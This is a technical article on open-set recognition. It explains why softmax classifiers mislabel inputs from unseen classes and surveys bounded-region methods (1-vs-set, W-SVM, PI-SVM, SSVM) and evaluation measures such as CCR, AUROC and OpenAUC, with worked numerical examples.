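# Open-set recognition: rejecting classes that were absent from training

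## What a classifier must do when it meets an unknown class

In open-set recognition, a classifier must identify inputs from the classes in its training data and reject inputs from any other class. Most classifiers are tested in the easier closed-set setting, where developers fix a list of classes, collect labelled examples of each, and measure accuracy on new examples of the same classes. In use, a classifier can also receive inputs from outside that list. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, mention a food classifier whose users upload selfies and a driving system that encounters an object absent from its training data. In both cases, the system should decline to label the input or hand it over to a human.

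The same problem comes up in text. A chatbot that sorts requests by intent will receive requests outside its scope, and a program that attributes documents to known writers will receive the work of impostors. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026) gives both examples and adds that researchers have explored text less than images. The formal definition came from image recognition too. In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues distinguished classification, where the set of classes is given, from recognition, where a system can recognise some classes among a much larger number of things it can't recognise. Their example is a biologist's program for recognising a single species of fish, which has to treat every other object that might appear in the picture as a possible negative.

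### From an image to a label

The layers of a neural network turn an image $x$ into a feature vector $F(x)$, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its last layer. The last layer holds a list of weights $W_k$ and a constant $b_k$ for each of the $K$ classes, and computes from them one raw score per class, the logit:

$$z_k(x) = W_k \cdot F(x) + b_k$$

A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the $K$ logits into probabilities:

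$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

Softmax divides each class's exponential by the sum of all the exponentials, so the $K$ class probabilities add up to 1 whatever the image shows. The highest is therefore at least $1/K$, and the network returns the class that has it.

A classifier for cats, dogs and horses, given a photograph of a raccoon, might produce logits of 2.0 for cat, 0.5 for dog and −0.5 for horse. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 0.61, which sum to about 9.64, so the probabilities are 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06. The classifier outputs "cat" with apparently fair confidence.

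The 0.77 is a conditional probability. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, write the output of such a network as $p(y \mid x, y \in \mathcal{C})$, the probability of label $y$ given the image $x$ and given that the true class is in the set $\mathcal{C}$ of known classes. Raccoon is not in that set, so the condition is false and 0.77 is not a useful estimate of the chance that the image shows a cat.

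*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) reported that networks spread probability evenly over the classes for only a small fraction of unknown inputs, so a low maximum probability identifies few of them. A network trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classified a picture of rocks as "baseball" and a fish from outside its classes as "hammerhead".

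The arithmetic partly explains why. Subtracting 5 from each of the raccoon's logits gives −3.0, −4.5 and −5.5 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. An image that activates every class weakly can therefore get the same probability of "cat" as one that activates "cat" strongly. If the constants $b_k$ are zero, doubling the feature magnitude, which is the length of the feature vector, doubles the logits to 4.0, 1.0 and −1.0 and raises the probability of "cat" to 0.95. Lengthening the vector further brings that probability closer to 1, even if the vector becomes far longer than those of real cats.

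### The task in formal terms

An open-set classifier needs one more output than an ordinary one. Besides the probabilities over the known classes, Vaze and colleagues require a score for whether the input belongs to any known class at all. Call this the rejection score $s(x)$, with a high value meaning "known", and compare it with a threshold $\tau$:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \begin{cases} \arg\max_k z_k(x) & \text{if } s(x) \ge \tau \\ \text{"unknown"} & \text{if } s(x) < \tau \end{cases}$$

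Papers use different sign conventions for the score. *Open Horizons* (2025), for instance, states the same rule with a score that is high for unknown inputs, which reverses the inequalities.

The most common rejection score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is 0.77 for the raccoon. Another is the maximum logit score (MLS), the highest logit, which is 2.0 here. With MSP and a threshold of 0.7, the system accepts the raccoon as a cat. Raising the threshold to 0.8 rejects the raccoon, but also every cat that scores below 0.8. If raccoon and cat scores overlap, no threshold $\tau$ can separate them completely, and raising $\tau$ to reject more raccoons also tends to reject more cats.

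The rule has to cope with an awkward asymmetry in the classes. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, start from an infinite set of all possible classes and divide it according to what the developers have at training time:

- A known class has labelled training examples, and the classifier should name it. Cat, dog and horse are the known classes of the example.
- Known unknowns are training examples of things to reject, which carry no known-class label. The developers might add a folder of sheep, cars and teapots for this purpose.
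- An unknown class has no training examples, and turns up only at test time. Raccoon is one, for as long as nobody puts raccoons into the folder.

The known classes and the folder are both finite, so infinitely many classes remain unknown no matter how much the developers collect. The literature uses "unknown" somewhat loosely. Dhamija and colleagues also apply it to the contents of the folder, and reserve "unknown unknown" for classes like the raccoon.

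An input can look unfamiliar even if its class was in the training data. Suppose a classifier is trained only on photographs, which include horses but not raccoons. A pencil drawing of a horse is an example of covariate shift, a change in how the same classes look. A photograph of a raccoon is an example of semantic shift, a change in which classes appear. A pencil drawing of a raccoon has both. Yang and colleagues define the terms through the joint distribution of inputs and labels. The inputs change in both cases, but the set of labels stays fixed under covariate shift and gains new labels under semantic shift. An open-set classifier should react to semantic shift but not to covariate shift, so it should reject the raccoon in either medium and still classify the drawn horse as a horse.

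### Four tasks that resemble it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, in its broad sense, flags inputs that differ from the training data in any way. An OOD detector should therefore flag the drawing of the horse, whereas an open-set classifier should return "horse".

Researchers disagree on how much this difference matters. Vaze and colleagues insist on it and confine open-set recognition to semantic novelty. Yang and colleagues argue that most work on OOD detection is also about semantic shift, and they treat the two tasks as nearly interchangeable for classification. They attribute the remaining differences largely to custom. OOD researchers usually take their unknown images from a different dataset and may train on extra examples of things to reject. Open-set researchers discourage such training because they want a theoretical bound on the risk from unknown classes. Yang and colleagues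 do recognize uses such as medical imaging, where a model should predict only on inputs that closely match its training data and should refuse even if only the appearance has changed. Whether a classifier should flag the drawn horse therefore depends on whether anyone wants it to handle drawings. For a paper on either task, checking which shift the test images contain is safer than relying on the title.

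An anomaly detector treats all its training data as a single normal category. Given a photograph of a horse, when horses are one of the known classes, it returns "normal", whereas an open-set classifier must return "horse". *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) explains why anomaly detectors are a poor basis for an open-set classifier. Merging the known classes into one loses the information that separates them, and even a separate detector for each class classifies poorly.

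*Classification with a reject option* is the related problem that people most easily mistake for open-set recognition, because the machinery can be identical. The classifier may abstain in doubtful cases. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* traces the standard model to a 1970 paper by Chow. In its simplest form, the model assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong label, 0 to a correct label, and some value $d$ in between to an abstention. Choosing the most likely class, which has probability $p_{\max}$, then has an expected loss of $1 - p_{\max}$, so the classifier should abstain whenever $p_{\max} < 1 - d$.

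With $d$ at 0.3, Chow's rule has a threshold of 0.7. If the classifier gives a blurred image of a cat 0.50 for cat, 0.45 for dog and 0.05 for horse, the rule abstains, correctly, since a guess would be wrong half the time. In open-set recognition the correct answer is "cat", because the animal belongs to a known class, and a rejection counts as an error. The raccoon, at 0.77, passes the same threshold and is labelled a cat. An open-set system that thresholds MSP makes the same comparison, so the tasks differ in the population of inputs and in what counts as an error. Geng and colleagues therefore class the reject option as closed-set, since its inputs all come from known classes and it rejects those that are hard to tell apart. Bendale and Boult make a corresponding complaint about thresholded softmax, which in their view rejects uncertain predictions but not unknown classes.

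*Zero-shot learning.* Suppose the developers have no photographs of zebras but supply a description, such as "shaped like a horse, with black and white stripes". A zero-shot classifier uses the description to label a photograph "zebra". An open-set classifier, which has no such description, should return "unknown". Geng and colleagues call classes with side information but no training examples "unknown known" classes.

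### Why an "other" class does not settle the matter

The obvious fix is to add a fourth output, "other", to the cat, dog and horse network and train it on the folder of sheep, cars and teapots. Object detectors routinely do this with their "background" class. Dhamija and colleagues accept that it helps, but they object to the assumption it requires. Developers must assume that if the network assigns the folder's images to "other" with probability near 1, it will also score "other" above every known class for any image of anything they left out. This is true by construction on common detection benchmarks such as PASCAL and MS-COCO, because the test images contain the same sort of background as the training images. It may not be true for a raccoon, which looks more like a cat than like a teapot, since the network labels the image "other" only if that output's logit is higher than the cat's.

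A larger folder of negative examples makes the assumption more plausible but never safe. Scheirer and colleagues quote Zhou and Huang, who adapted Tolstoy's line about happy and unhappy families to say that positive examples resemble one another, but "each negative example is negative in its own way." Scheirer and colleagues add that even a developer who knew every negative class usually couldn't gather enough positive examples to balance the negative examples needed to cover those classes.

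Training with a single "other" class also pushes the network to map sheep, cars and teapots to one region of feature space, regardless of what each has in common with the known classes. Dhamija and colleagues count this as a limitation of the method, which seems fair. Sheep and horses both have legs and fur and appear in fields, but training has to place the sheep's features near the teapot's despite these similarities.

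### Two positions on what rejection needs

Scheirer and colleagues think the fault lies in the shape of the region a classifier accepts as known. Their example is a support vector machine, which separates classes with a flat boundary, trained to tell dogs from frogs and birds. It labels everything on the dog side of the boundary a dog, at any distance, so a raccoon that falls there is labelled a dog even though no training example lies near it. They argue that a system needs an explicit limit on how far from the training examples it can apply a known label, and that the designer should minimise open-space risk, roughly the share of the region labelled "known" that lies far from all training data. Bendale and Boult extended the argument to deep networks, writing that softmax does not meet the formal definition of open-set recognition, with or without a threshold.

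Vaze and colleagues take a much more relaxed view. They argue that a well-trained ordinary classifier with a simple score such as MLS rejects unknown classes about as well as methods designed for the purpose. Their theoretical reason is that more accurate classifiers should also be better calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right, so low confidence should be a better sign of a new class. This inference is questionable because it treats inputs the classifier often gets wrong as likely to come from a new class. *Learning and the Unknown* (Boult, Cruz and colleagues, 2019) had already rejected it, arguing that uncertain is not the same as unknown and that an unknown input need not look uncertain to the system.

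Unknown classes that closely resemble known ones are hard to reject, whether a method uses a threshold on a single score or a limit on distance. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, report that methods with a single score and threshold widely accept such inputs with high confidence, and that a stronger encoder, the part of the network that computes the features, can make this worse. Bendale and Boult acknowledged that an unfamiliar species of shark may produce activations too close to those of a known shark for their distance-based method to reject it, so they kept a threshold on uncertainty for such cases.

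## Limiting the region that may be called known

The classifier that Scheirer and colleagues set out to repair was the linear support vector machine (SVM). In its binary form it separates the training examples of one class, the positives, from all the other training examples, the negatives. Training finds a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and the machine labels a feature vector $x$ positive when

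$$w \cdot x + b > 0$$

Training places the boundary, where the sum is zero, so that the margin, the gap between positives and negatives, is as wide as possible. The accepted region is a half-space, and moving a feature vector in the direction of $w$ raises its score without limit. This is why the machine in the earlier example classifies everything on the dog side as a dog.

A stricter threshold on the score doesn't help, because the accepted region is still a half-space. Requiring a score of 5 instead of 0 only moves the boundary towards the dogs, and beyond it the scores still rise with distance from the boundary. The last layer of a neural network computes each logit with the same kind of sum, so a network that accepts an input whenever its highest logit passes a threshold accepts a union of half-spaces in feature space.

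### Open-space risk

Ideally, a developer would choose the classifier with the lowest expected error over known and unknown classes together. This requires the distribution of the unknown classes, which nobody has. Scheirer and colleagues point out that the developer does know where the positive training examples lie, and that far from them, in open space, there is no good basis for assigning the label. They first consider treating all labels as equally likely there, but a constant probability over an infinite space can't integrate to 1. So they draw a large ball $S_o$ around the training data and compare volumes inside it. Let $f(x)$ be 1 where the classifier accepts and 0 where it does not, and let $O$ be the open space in the ball. Open-space risk is then

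$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

This is the fraction of the accepted region that lies in open space.

Suppose there is one feature, the positives fill the interval from 0 to 1, the "ball" runs from −10 to 10, and everything outside the positives' interval counts as open space. A classifier that accepts every $x$ above 0 accepts a length of 10 inside the ball, of which 9 is open space, so its risk is 0.9. A classifier that accepts only the interval from −0.5 to 1.5 accepts a length of 2, of which 1 is open space, so its risk is 0.5. Extending the ball to run from −100 to 100 raises the first classifier's risk to 0.99 but leaves the second's at 0.5.

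Accepting exactly the interval from 0 to 1 would bring the risk down to zero, but so would accepting only 0.4 to 0.6, which rejects most of the positives. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as a trade-off between open-space risk and the error on the training data, called empirical risk:

$$\arg\min_f \; \{ R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_E(f) \}$$

Here $R_E$ is the empirical risk, computed on the positives and the known negatives, and $\lambda_r$ sets its weight. They favour the inverse of the F-measure for $R_E$. The F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted inputs that are positive) and recall (the share of positives that the classifier accepts). They also allow hard limits on training error, such as a maximum false acceptance rate for a face-matching system.

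### A second plane

Their own solution, the 1-vs-set machine, keeps the SVM's boundary, plane $A$, and adds a parallel plane $\Omega$ on the far side of the positives. The machine accepts an input only if it falls between the two. Training starts with an ordinary linear SVM, scores every training example with it, and puts $\Omega$ at the highest score of any positive. A greedy search then moves each plane from one training score to the next, inwards or outwards, to lower the sum of the empirical risk and a simplified open-space risk for slabs:

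$$R_\varsigma = t + \frac{1}{t} + p_A\omega_A + p_\Omega\omega_\Omega$$

Here $t$ is the thickness of the slab divided by the minimum thickness that holds all the positives. For a slab of exactly that minimum thickness, $t$ is 1 and the first two terms add up to 1 + 1 = 2. Doubling or halving the thickness raises the sum to 2.5, so the formula penalises a slab that is too thick or too thin. The last two terms cover the space right next to each plane. The user sets their weights, the "pressures" $p_A$ and $p_\Omega$, and a final step uses them to shift each plane within the gap between neighbouring training points.

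Scheirer and colleagues tested the 1-vs-set machine by training on Caltech 256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories, and taking test negatives from ImageNet. In the smaller of two set-ups, each classifier learned one class from 70 positive images and 14 images from each of five other classes, then was tested on 30 positives and 435 negatives from 87 classes. The larger set-up had 6,330 test negatives from 211 classes. The 1-vs-set machines had a significantly higher F-measure than SVMs that also used a flat boundary in all comparisons but one. When the number of negative classes in training was cut from 30 to 3, every classifier got worse, but with 3 negative classes the 1-vs-set machine made 8,129 fewer false acceptances than the linear SVM. One weakness of the design is that the test positives and negatives came from different datasets, so the classifiers may have rejected some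 images because of covariate shift rather than because their classes were new.

The face-matching test avoids that problem because all its photographs come from one collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild. Twelve people served as known classes and 82 others as impostors. The linear SVM and the 1-vs-set machine scored about equally well without impostors, but the 1-vs-set machine scored much higher once impostors were included, and the difference was significant at every level tested. The linear SVM's good performance in the closed test was therefore a poor guide to how it would handle impostors.

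Two planes enclose an interval when there is one feature, but an infinitely long strip when there are two. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) objects that such a slab still occupies an infinite space. Scheirer and colleagues had defended the slab by noting that its share of a ball's volume shrinks to zero as the ball grows, but their definition of open-space risk divides by the accepted volume, not the ball's. For example, a strip of width 1 through the middle of a disc of radius 10 covers about 6% of the disc. If the training data lie inside a central disc of radius 1, about 90% of the strip lies outside that central disc. At radius 100, the figures are 0.6% and 99%. By the original formula, the slab's risk therefore approaches 1, as a half-space's does. Scheirer and colleagues themselves called the machine only a first step.

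### Membership that falls with distance

*Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Jain and Boult, 2014) replaced the planes with a condition on the score. In a compact abating probability (CAP) model, the probability that an input belongs to a class decreases as the input moves from the known data towards open space. A threshold on this probability bounds the accepted region in every direction, provided that the probability eventually drops below it.

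In the one-feature example, let membership be $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance to the nearest positive. A threshold of 0.61 accepts inputs up to about 0.5 away, which gives the interval from −0.5 to 1.5 again. A threshold of 0.1 accepts inputs up to 2.3 away and raises the risk to 0.82. Any threshold above zero leaves a finite interval because membership falls towards zero with distance. If membership levelled off at 0.3 instead, a threshold of 0.2 would accept the entire line.

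The paper's main algorithm, the Weibull-calibrated SVM (W-SVM), gets its distance from a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, a measure of similarity between two feature vectors:

$$K(x, x') = e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x' \rVert^2}$$

The kernel equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by $\gamma$. For each known class, W-SVM works as follows:

1. A one-class SVM, which learns from that class's examples alone, scores the input. This is the CAP model, and if its output is too low the class is out of the running.
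2. A binary SVM, trained to separate the class from the other known classes, gives a second score. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample, turns that score into two probabilities. One is the probability that the input belongs to the class, and the other is the probability that it does not belong to the known negatives.
3. The product of the two is the final probability for the class. The classifier returns the class with the highest product, or rejects the input if even that is too low.

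W-SVM combines a one-class SVM, which limits the region that may be called known, with a binary SVM, which separates the known classes but sets no such limit. Scheirer, Jain and Boult report that W-SVM significantly outperformed the best existing methods on open-set object detection and character recognition.

PI-SVM, where PI stands for "probability of inclusion", drops the one-class model and relies on the binary SVM. Jain, Scheirer and Boult (2014), in *Multi-class Open Set Recognition Using Probability of Inclusion*, train one RBF-kernel SVM per class, with all the other known classes as negatives. They then collect the scores of the class's own training examples, discard any that are not above zero, and keep the lowest of the rest, since these belong to the examples nearest the boundary. To those low scores they fit a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values. A new input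 with score $s$ then has the inclusion probability

$$P_I = 1 - e^{-\left(\frac{s - \tau}{\lambda}\right)^{\kappa}}$$

where $\tau$, $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ are the location, scale and shape of the fitted curve. With values of 0, 1 and 2, a score of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.22 and a score of 2 gives 0.98. The classifier weights these probabilities by how common each class is, picks the highest, and rejects the input if it falls below a threshold.

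Jain and colleagues found that fitting to the lowest 5% of scores rather than the lowest 20% could change accuracy by 15 to 20%, and that different models needed different fractions. They chose to keep 1.5 times as many scores as there were positive support vectors, the training examples that fix the position of the SVM's boundary, because a complicated boundary has more support vectors.

On the 88-class Caltech and ImageNet test, PI-SVM improved on the 1-vs-set machine's F-measure by 12 to 22%. Jain and colleagues also trained on six of MNIST's ten handwritten digits and added the other four at test time. An ordinary SVM was about 98% accurate when trained on all the test digits. When four were missing from training, its performance fell sharply, even with a rejection threshold, while PI-SVM's fell much less. However, they set the rejection threshold to half the test's openness, a number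 that rises with the share of test classes missing from training and that nobody knows outside an experiment. The laboratory at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs that developed both PI-SVM and W-SVM describes W-SVM as generally more accurate but requiring more computation.

### When an RBF machine has a bounded region

An RBF kernel falls to zero with distance, so it might seem that any SVM built on one would accept only a bounded region. Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016), in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*, show that this depends on a single number. An RBF-kernel SVM computes

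$$h(x) = \sum_i y_i \alpha_i K(x_i, x) + b$$

and accepts $x$ when $h(x)$ is positive. The sum runs over the training examples $x_i$, each with a label $y_i$ of +1 or −1 and a weight $\alpha_i$ from training. Far from all of them every kernel value approaches zero and only the constant $b$, the bias, remains. If $b$ is negative, the machine rejects everything beyond some distance. If $b$ is positive, it accepts everything beyond some distance.

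A machine with one positive example at 0, a weight of 1 and $\gamma = 1$ computes $e^{-x^2} + b$. With $b = -0.2$ it accepts inputs within 1.27 of the example, and with $b = 0.2$ it accepts the whole line. According to the theorem, the region is bounded if and only if $b$ is negative. The case $b = 0$ is slightly more complicated than this suggests, because the sum can approach zero from above or below depending on the training data, a point acknowledged elsewhere in the paper.

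This result implies that PI-SVM can label points as known no matter how far they are from the training data. Its score approaches $b$ far from the data, and if $b$ lies among the scores to which the Weibull curve was fitted, the inclusion probability there can stay above the threshold. W-SVM avoids this problem because of its one-class stage. Mendes Júnior and colleagues stress that this stage, not extreme value theory, provides the bound.

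Their own method, the specialized SVM (SSVM), adds one term to the usual training objective:

$$\min_{w,b,\xi} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i + \lambda b$$

The first two terms are standard and favor a wide margin while penalizing the amounts $\xi_i$ by which training examples violate it. The new term $\lambda b$ penalizes a large bias, so raising $\lambda$ pushes $b$ down. The search for good settings discards any model whose $b$ is not negative. The paper gives no proof that settings chosen on part of the training data will still give a negative $b$ on all of it, though they always did in its experiments.

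Mendes Júnior and colleagues compared nine methods on about twenty data sets, with 3, 6, 9 or 12 known classes and the rest unknown. SSVM ranked first on most measures, followed closely by PI-SVM, which does not guarantee a bounded region. PI-SVM's region was probably bounded in most of these tests anyway, so the close result doesn't quite show that the guarantee has little practical value. PI-SVM trains each class against all the rest, and the researchers found that most ordinary SVMs trained this way already had a negative bias. Their informal explanation is that the many negatives tend to surround the positives. When they trained each class against just one other, only about half of the SVMs had a negative bias.

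### What a bounded region leaves open

Scheirer and colleagues call their formula only one theoretical possibility, and it leaves a lot for the user to decide, including how far from the data open space begins. If it begins 0.5 away from the nearest positive example, the interval from −0.5 to 1.5 has a risk of 0 instead of 0.5.

Someone also has to choose the space in which to measure volume. Suppose a developer replaces the single feature $x$ with $u = x/(1+|x|)$, which keeps all inputs in the same order but maps the infinite line to the interval from −1 to 1. The positives now fill 0 to 0.5. The classifier that accepts every $x$ above 0 now accepts every $u$ between 0 and 1, so its risk is 0.5. The more careful classifier, which accepted $x$ from −0.5 to 1.5, now has a risk of 0.46. Both classifiers give the same answers as before, but their risks, previously 0.9 and 0.5, are now almost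 equal, and the half-line has become a bounded region.

*A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues, 2020) proves that if a neural network's inputs are bounded, as pixel values are, and the network combines finitely many bounded functions, then all its feature vectors lie inside some finite box. Any classifier on those features has bounded open-space risk if it rejects everything outside the box. But no image can produce a feature vector outside the box, so this rule never rejects anything. Adding it would give bounded open-space risk even to thresholded softmax, which Bendale and Boult had ruled out on formal grounds.

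The review is especially telling because Boult, who co-wrote the 2013 definition, also co-wrote the review. Jafarzadeh and colleagues assume bounded risk in their own definitions, and they suggest that overlap between the features of known and unknown classes is at least as big a problem as features far from the data. Their theorem doesn't undermine the original objective, which requires open space to be a small share of the region, because a finite region can still be almost entirely open space. But the theorem does mean that proving a deep classifier's region is bounded shows very little about what the classifier will reject.

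A small region in feature space can also correspond to a large region in input space. If a network computes a feature from the first of two measurements and ignores the second, then accepting feature values between 0 and 1 accepts every possible value of the second measurement, so the accepted region is again an infinite slab. Pixel values are bounded, but a network may still map an image that looks nothing like a cat to the middle of the cat features, and a limit on distance in feature space will then accept it.

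Some unknown classes resemble known ones. In the one-feature example, suppose all the inputs of an unknown class lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The classifier that accepts exactly 0 to 1 accepts every one of them, yet its open-space risk is zero. Because open-space risk measures volume, it gives full weight to empty regions where no input ever arrives and none to unknown inputs that fall among the training data.

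Later theory replaces volume with probability. *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning* (2021) averages the loss over the distribution $Q$ of the inputs that the classifier will actually meet, of which a share $\alpha$ belongs to unknown classes:

$$R_Q^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)R_{P,k}(h) + \max\{R_Q(h, \text{unk}) - (1-\alpha)R_{P,k}(h, \text{unk}),\, 0\}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss of the classifier $h$ on the known classes, weighted by their share. In the second term, $R_Q(h, \text{unk})$ is the average loss if "unknown" were the right answer for every input. Subtracting the part that comes from known classes leaves the loss on the unknown ones. Suppose a fifth of the inputs come from the unknown class between 0.4 and 0.6 and each error counts as 1. The classifier that accepts 0 to 1 makes no errors on the known class, so the first term is 0. It never answers "unknown", so the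 second is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The total is 0.2, whereas the open-space risk was zero. Computing this total requires information about future inputs, including those from unknown classes. Scheirer and colleagues had considered risk models with class probabilities but chose volume because such models would need further assumptions about unseen classes.

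## Measuring rejection and naming together

In an experiment, unlike in deployment, researchers know which inputs come from unknown classes, so they can count the system's mistakes. The system can mislabel or reject an input from a known class, or accept one from an unknown class. Published measures differ mainly in which of these mistakes they count and how they combine them.

Suppose a test has ten inputs. Five come from known classes and have rejection scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. The classifier misclassifies only the input that scored 0.8, so it gets four of the five right and its closed-set accuracy is 0.8. The other five inputs come from unknown classes and score 0.75, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

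### Two rates at one threshold

Dhamija and colleagues proposed computing two rates, one for each group of inputs. The correct classification rate (CCR) is the share of known inputs that the system both accepts and labels correctly. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unknown inputs that it accepts. If $\mathcal{K}$ and $\mathcal{U}$ are the known and unknown test inputs, $y(x)$ is the true class and $\hat{k}(x)$ is the class the classifier picks, then

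$$\text{CCR}(\tau) = \frac{|\{x \in \mathcal{K} : \hat{k}(x) = y(x),\ s(x) \ge \tau\}|}{|\mathcal{K}|} \qquad \text{FPR}(\tau) = \frac{|\{x \in \mathcal{U} : s(x) \ge \tau\}|}{|\mathcal{U}|}$$

The original definition used softmax probabilities. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) uses this more general form, which works with any rejection score.

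At a threshold of 0.55, the system accepts four known inputs and labels three of them correctly, so the CCR is 3/5 = 0.6. It also accepts one unknown input, which scored 0.75, so the FPR is 1/5 = 0.2.

### The F-measure

Scheirer and colleagues judged their machines by the F-measure. With several known classes, a true positive (TP) is a known input that the system accepts and labels correctly. A false positive (FP) is any accepted input with a wrong label, which includes every accepted unknown. A false negative (FN) is a known input that doesn't get its own label. Pooled over the known classes, the F-measure is

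$$F = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FP} + \text{FN}}$$

| Threshold | CCR | FPR | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 0 (accepts everything) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.53 |

A system that never rejects anything gets an F-measure of 0.53 here, almost twice that of a system that rejects every unknown input. The best value, 0.67, comes from a threshold that nobody could have picked without seeing the unknown inputs. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) criticises researchers for optimising the threshold on the test set and often reporting only the highest F-measure.

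The F-measure also depends on how many unknown inputs the test contains. With ten copies of each unknown input, the F-measure at a threshold of 0.55 would drop from 0.60 to 0.32, while CCR and FPR would stay the same. Dhamija and colleagues raise the same objection to plots of accuracy or precision at different confidence levels.

*OpenAUC* (2022) argues more formally against the F-measure. The example at 0.55 would have the same F-measure if the system instead rejected the mislabelled known input at 0.8 and accepted the unknown input at 0.5 under the known input's wrong label. There would still be three true positives, two false positives and two false negatives, so the F-measure would stay at 0.60, but the FPR would double to 0.4. According to the paper's first proposition, repeating this swap can make the system accept every unknown input without changing the F-measure, provided there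 are at least as many false positives as correctly rejected unknowns.

That condition is too loose. Each swap uses up a mislabelled known input that the system had accepted, but the count of false positives also includes accepted unknowns. If the classifier had accepted and correctly labelled all five known inputs, no swap would be possible, and accepting more unknowns would lower the F-measure. The loophole is therefore only as large as the classifier's error rate on known classes.

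The F-measure can be insensitive in practice too. *OpenAUC* includes experiments on photographs of bird species, where the unknown species are graded easy, medium or hard by how much they differ from the known ones. For a plain softmax classifier, AUROC fell from 79.7% on the easy species to 66.9% on the hard ones, while the pooled F-measure at its best threshold rose from 69.0% to 70.8%.

The paper makes a similar argument against normalized accuracy, a weighted average of one score for known inputs and one for unknown inputs. The paper defines the score for unknown inputs as the share of *rejected* inputs that are unknown, so a system can raise it by accepting one known and one unknown input that it had rejected. The problem comes from this definition, because the same change would lower the score if it were the share of unknown inputs that the system rejects.

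### AUROC and the false positive rate at 95%

AUROC doesn't require a threshold. It is the chance that a random known input scores higher than a random unknown one. The example has five of each, which makes 25 pairs. The known inputs at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than all five unknowns, those at 0.7 and 0.6 score higher than four of them, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than three. The known input therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.84.

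AUROC counts the input at 0.8 as correctly ranked against every unknown input, even though the classifier gives it the wrong label. AUROC measures only the separation of known from unknown, so Vaze and colleagues also report closed-set accuracy.

Papers on OOD detection often also report the false positive rate (FPR) at the threshold where the system accepts 95% of known inputs. With only five known inputs, reaching 95% means accepting all five, which requires lowering the threshold to 0.4 and gives an FPR of 0.4. At 80% acceptance, the FPR would be 0.2, so a single low-scoring known input doubles the result. This measure doesn't depend on labels either.

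The bird experiments use a different measure with a similar name, the *error rate* at 95% acceptance. It is the share of all inputs, known and unknown, that fall on the wrong side of the threshold. In the example this is 2/10 = 0.2, not 0.4, and it changes with the mix of known and unknown inputs. On the hard bird species, a well-trained ordinary classifier had an AUROC of 76.3% and an error rate of 52.3% at this threshold.

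### The open-set classification rate curve

Dhamija and colleagues plot CCR against FPR as the threshold falls, and call the result the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve. At its right-hand end, where the system accepts everything, CCR equals the closed-set accuracy. The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every score in the example would leave it unchanged, even though different inputs would pass a threshold of 0.55.

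AUOSCR is the area under this curve. In the example, each unknown input accounts for a fifth of the horizontal axis. The height of the curve over each fifth is the share of known inputs that have the right label and score above that unknown:

$$\text{AUOSCR} = \tfrac{1}{5}(0.2 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8) = 0.64$$

*OpenAUC* shows that such an area is also a probability. With high scores meaning "known", its measure is

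$$\text{OpenAUC} = P\big(\hat{k}(x_k) = y(x_k)\ \text{and}\ s(x_k) > s(x_u)\big)$$

for a random known input $x_k$ and a random unknown input $x_u$. This is the AUROC comparison with the added requirement that the known input has the right label. The five pairs won by the mislabelled input no longer count, which leaves 16 of 25, or 0.64 again.

OpenAUC equals AUOSCR when no two inputs have the same score. The paper's contribution is to drop the assumption that the rejection score comes from the class probabilities, and to replace the numerical integral with a count of pairs. This also makes OpenAUC easy to compute with any standard AUROC program, once the score of every misclassified known input has been lowered below the scores of all the unknowns.

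If the classifier improves and correctly labels the input that scored 0.8, AUOSCR rises from 0.64 to 0.84 while AUROC remains at 0.84. AUOSCR can also rise when both AUROC and closed-set accuracy stay the same. Suppose instead that the input remains mislabelled but exchanges scores with the correctly labelled input at 0.4. Accuracy is still 0.8 and AUROC is still 0.84, but AUOSCR rises from 0.64 to 0.72, and the CCR at a threshold of 0.55 rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The system is better after the exchange because it is less confident about the input it gets wrong.

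The third proposition in *OpenAUC* uses the same exchange in the other direction to show that no formula combining only closed-set accuracy and AUROC, whether a sum or a product, can detect this kind of difference. The two numbers do limit AUOSCR, which can't be higher than the lower of them or less than their sum minus 1. With 0.8 and 0.84, the range is 0.64 to 0.80, so the original example was the worst possible case.

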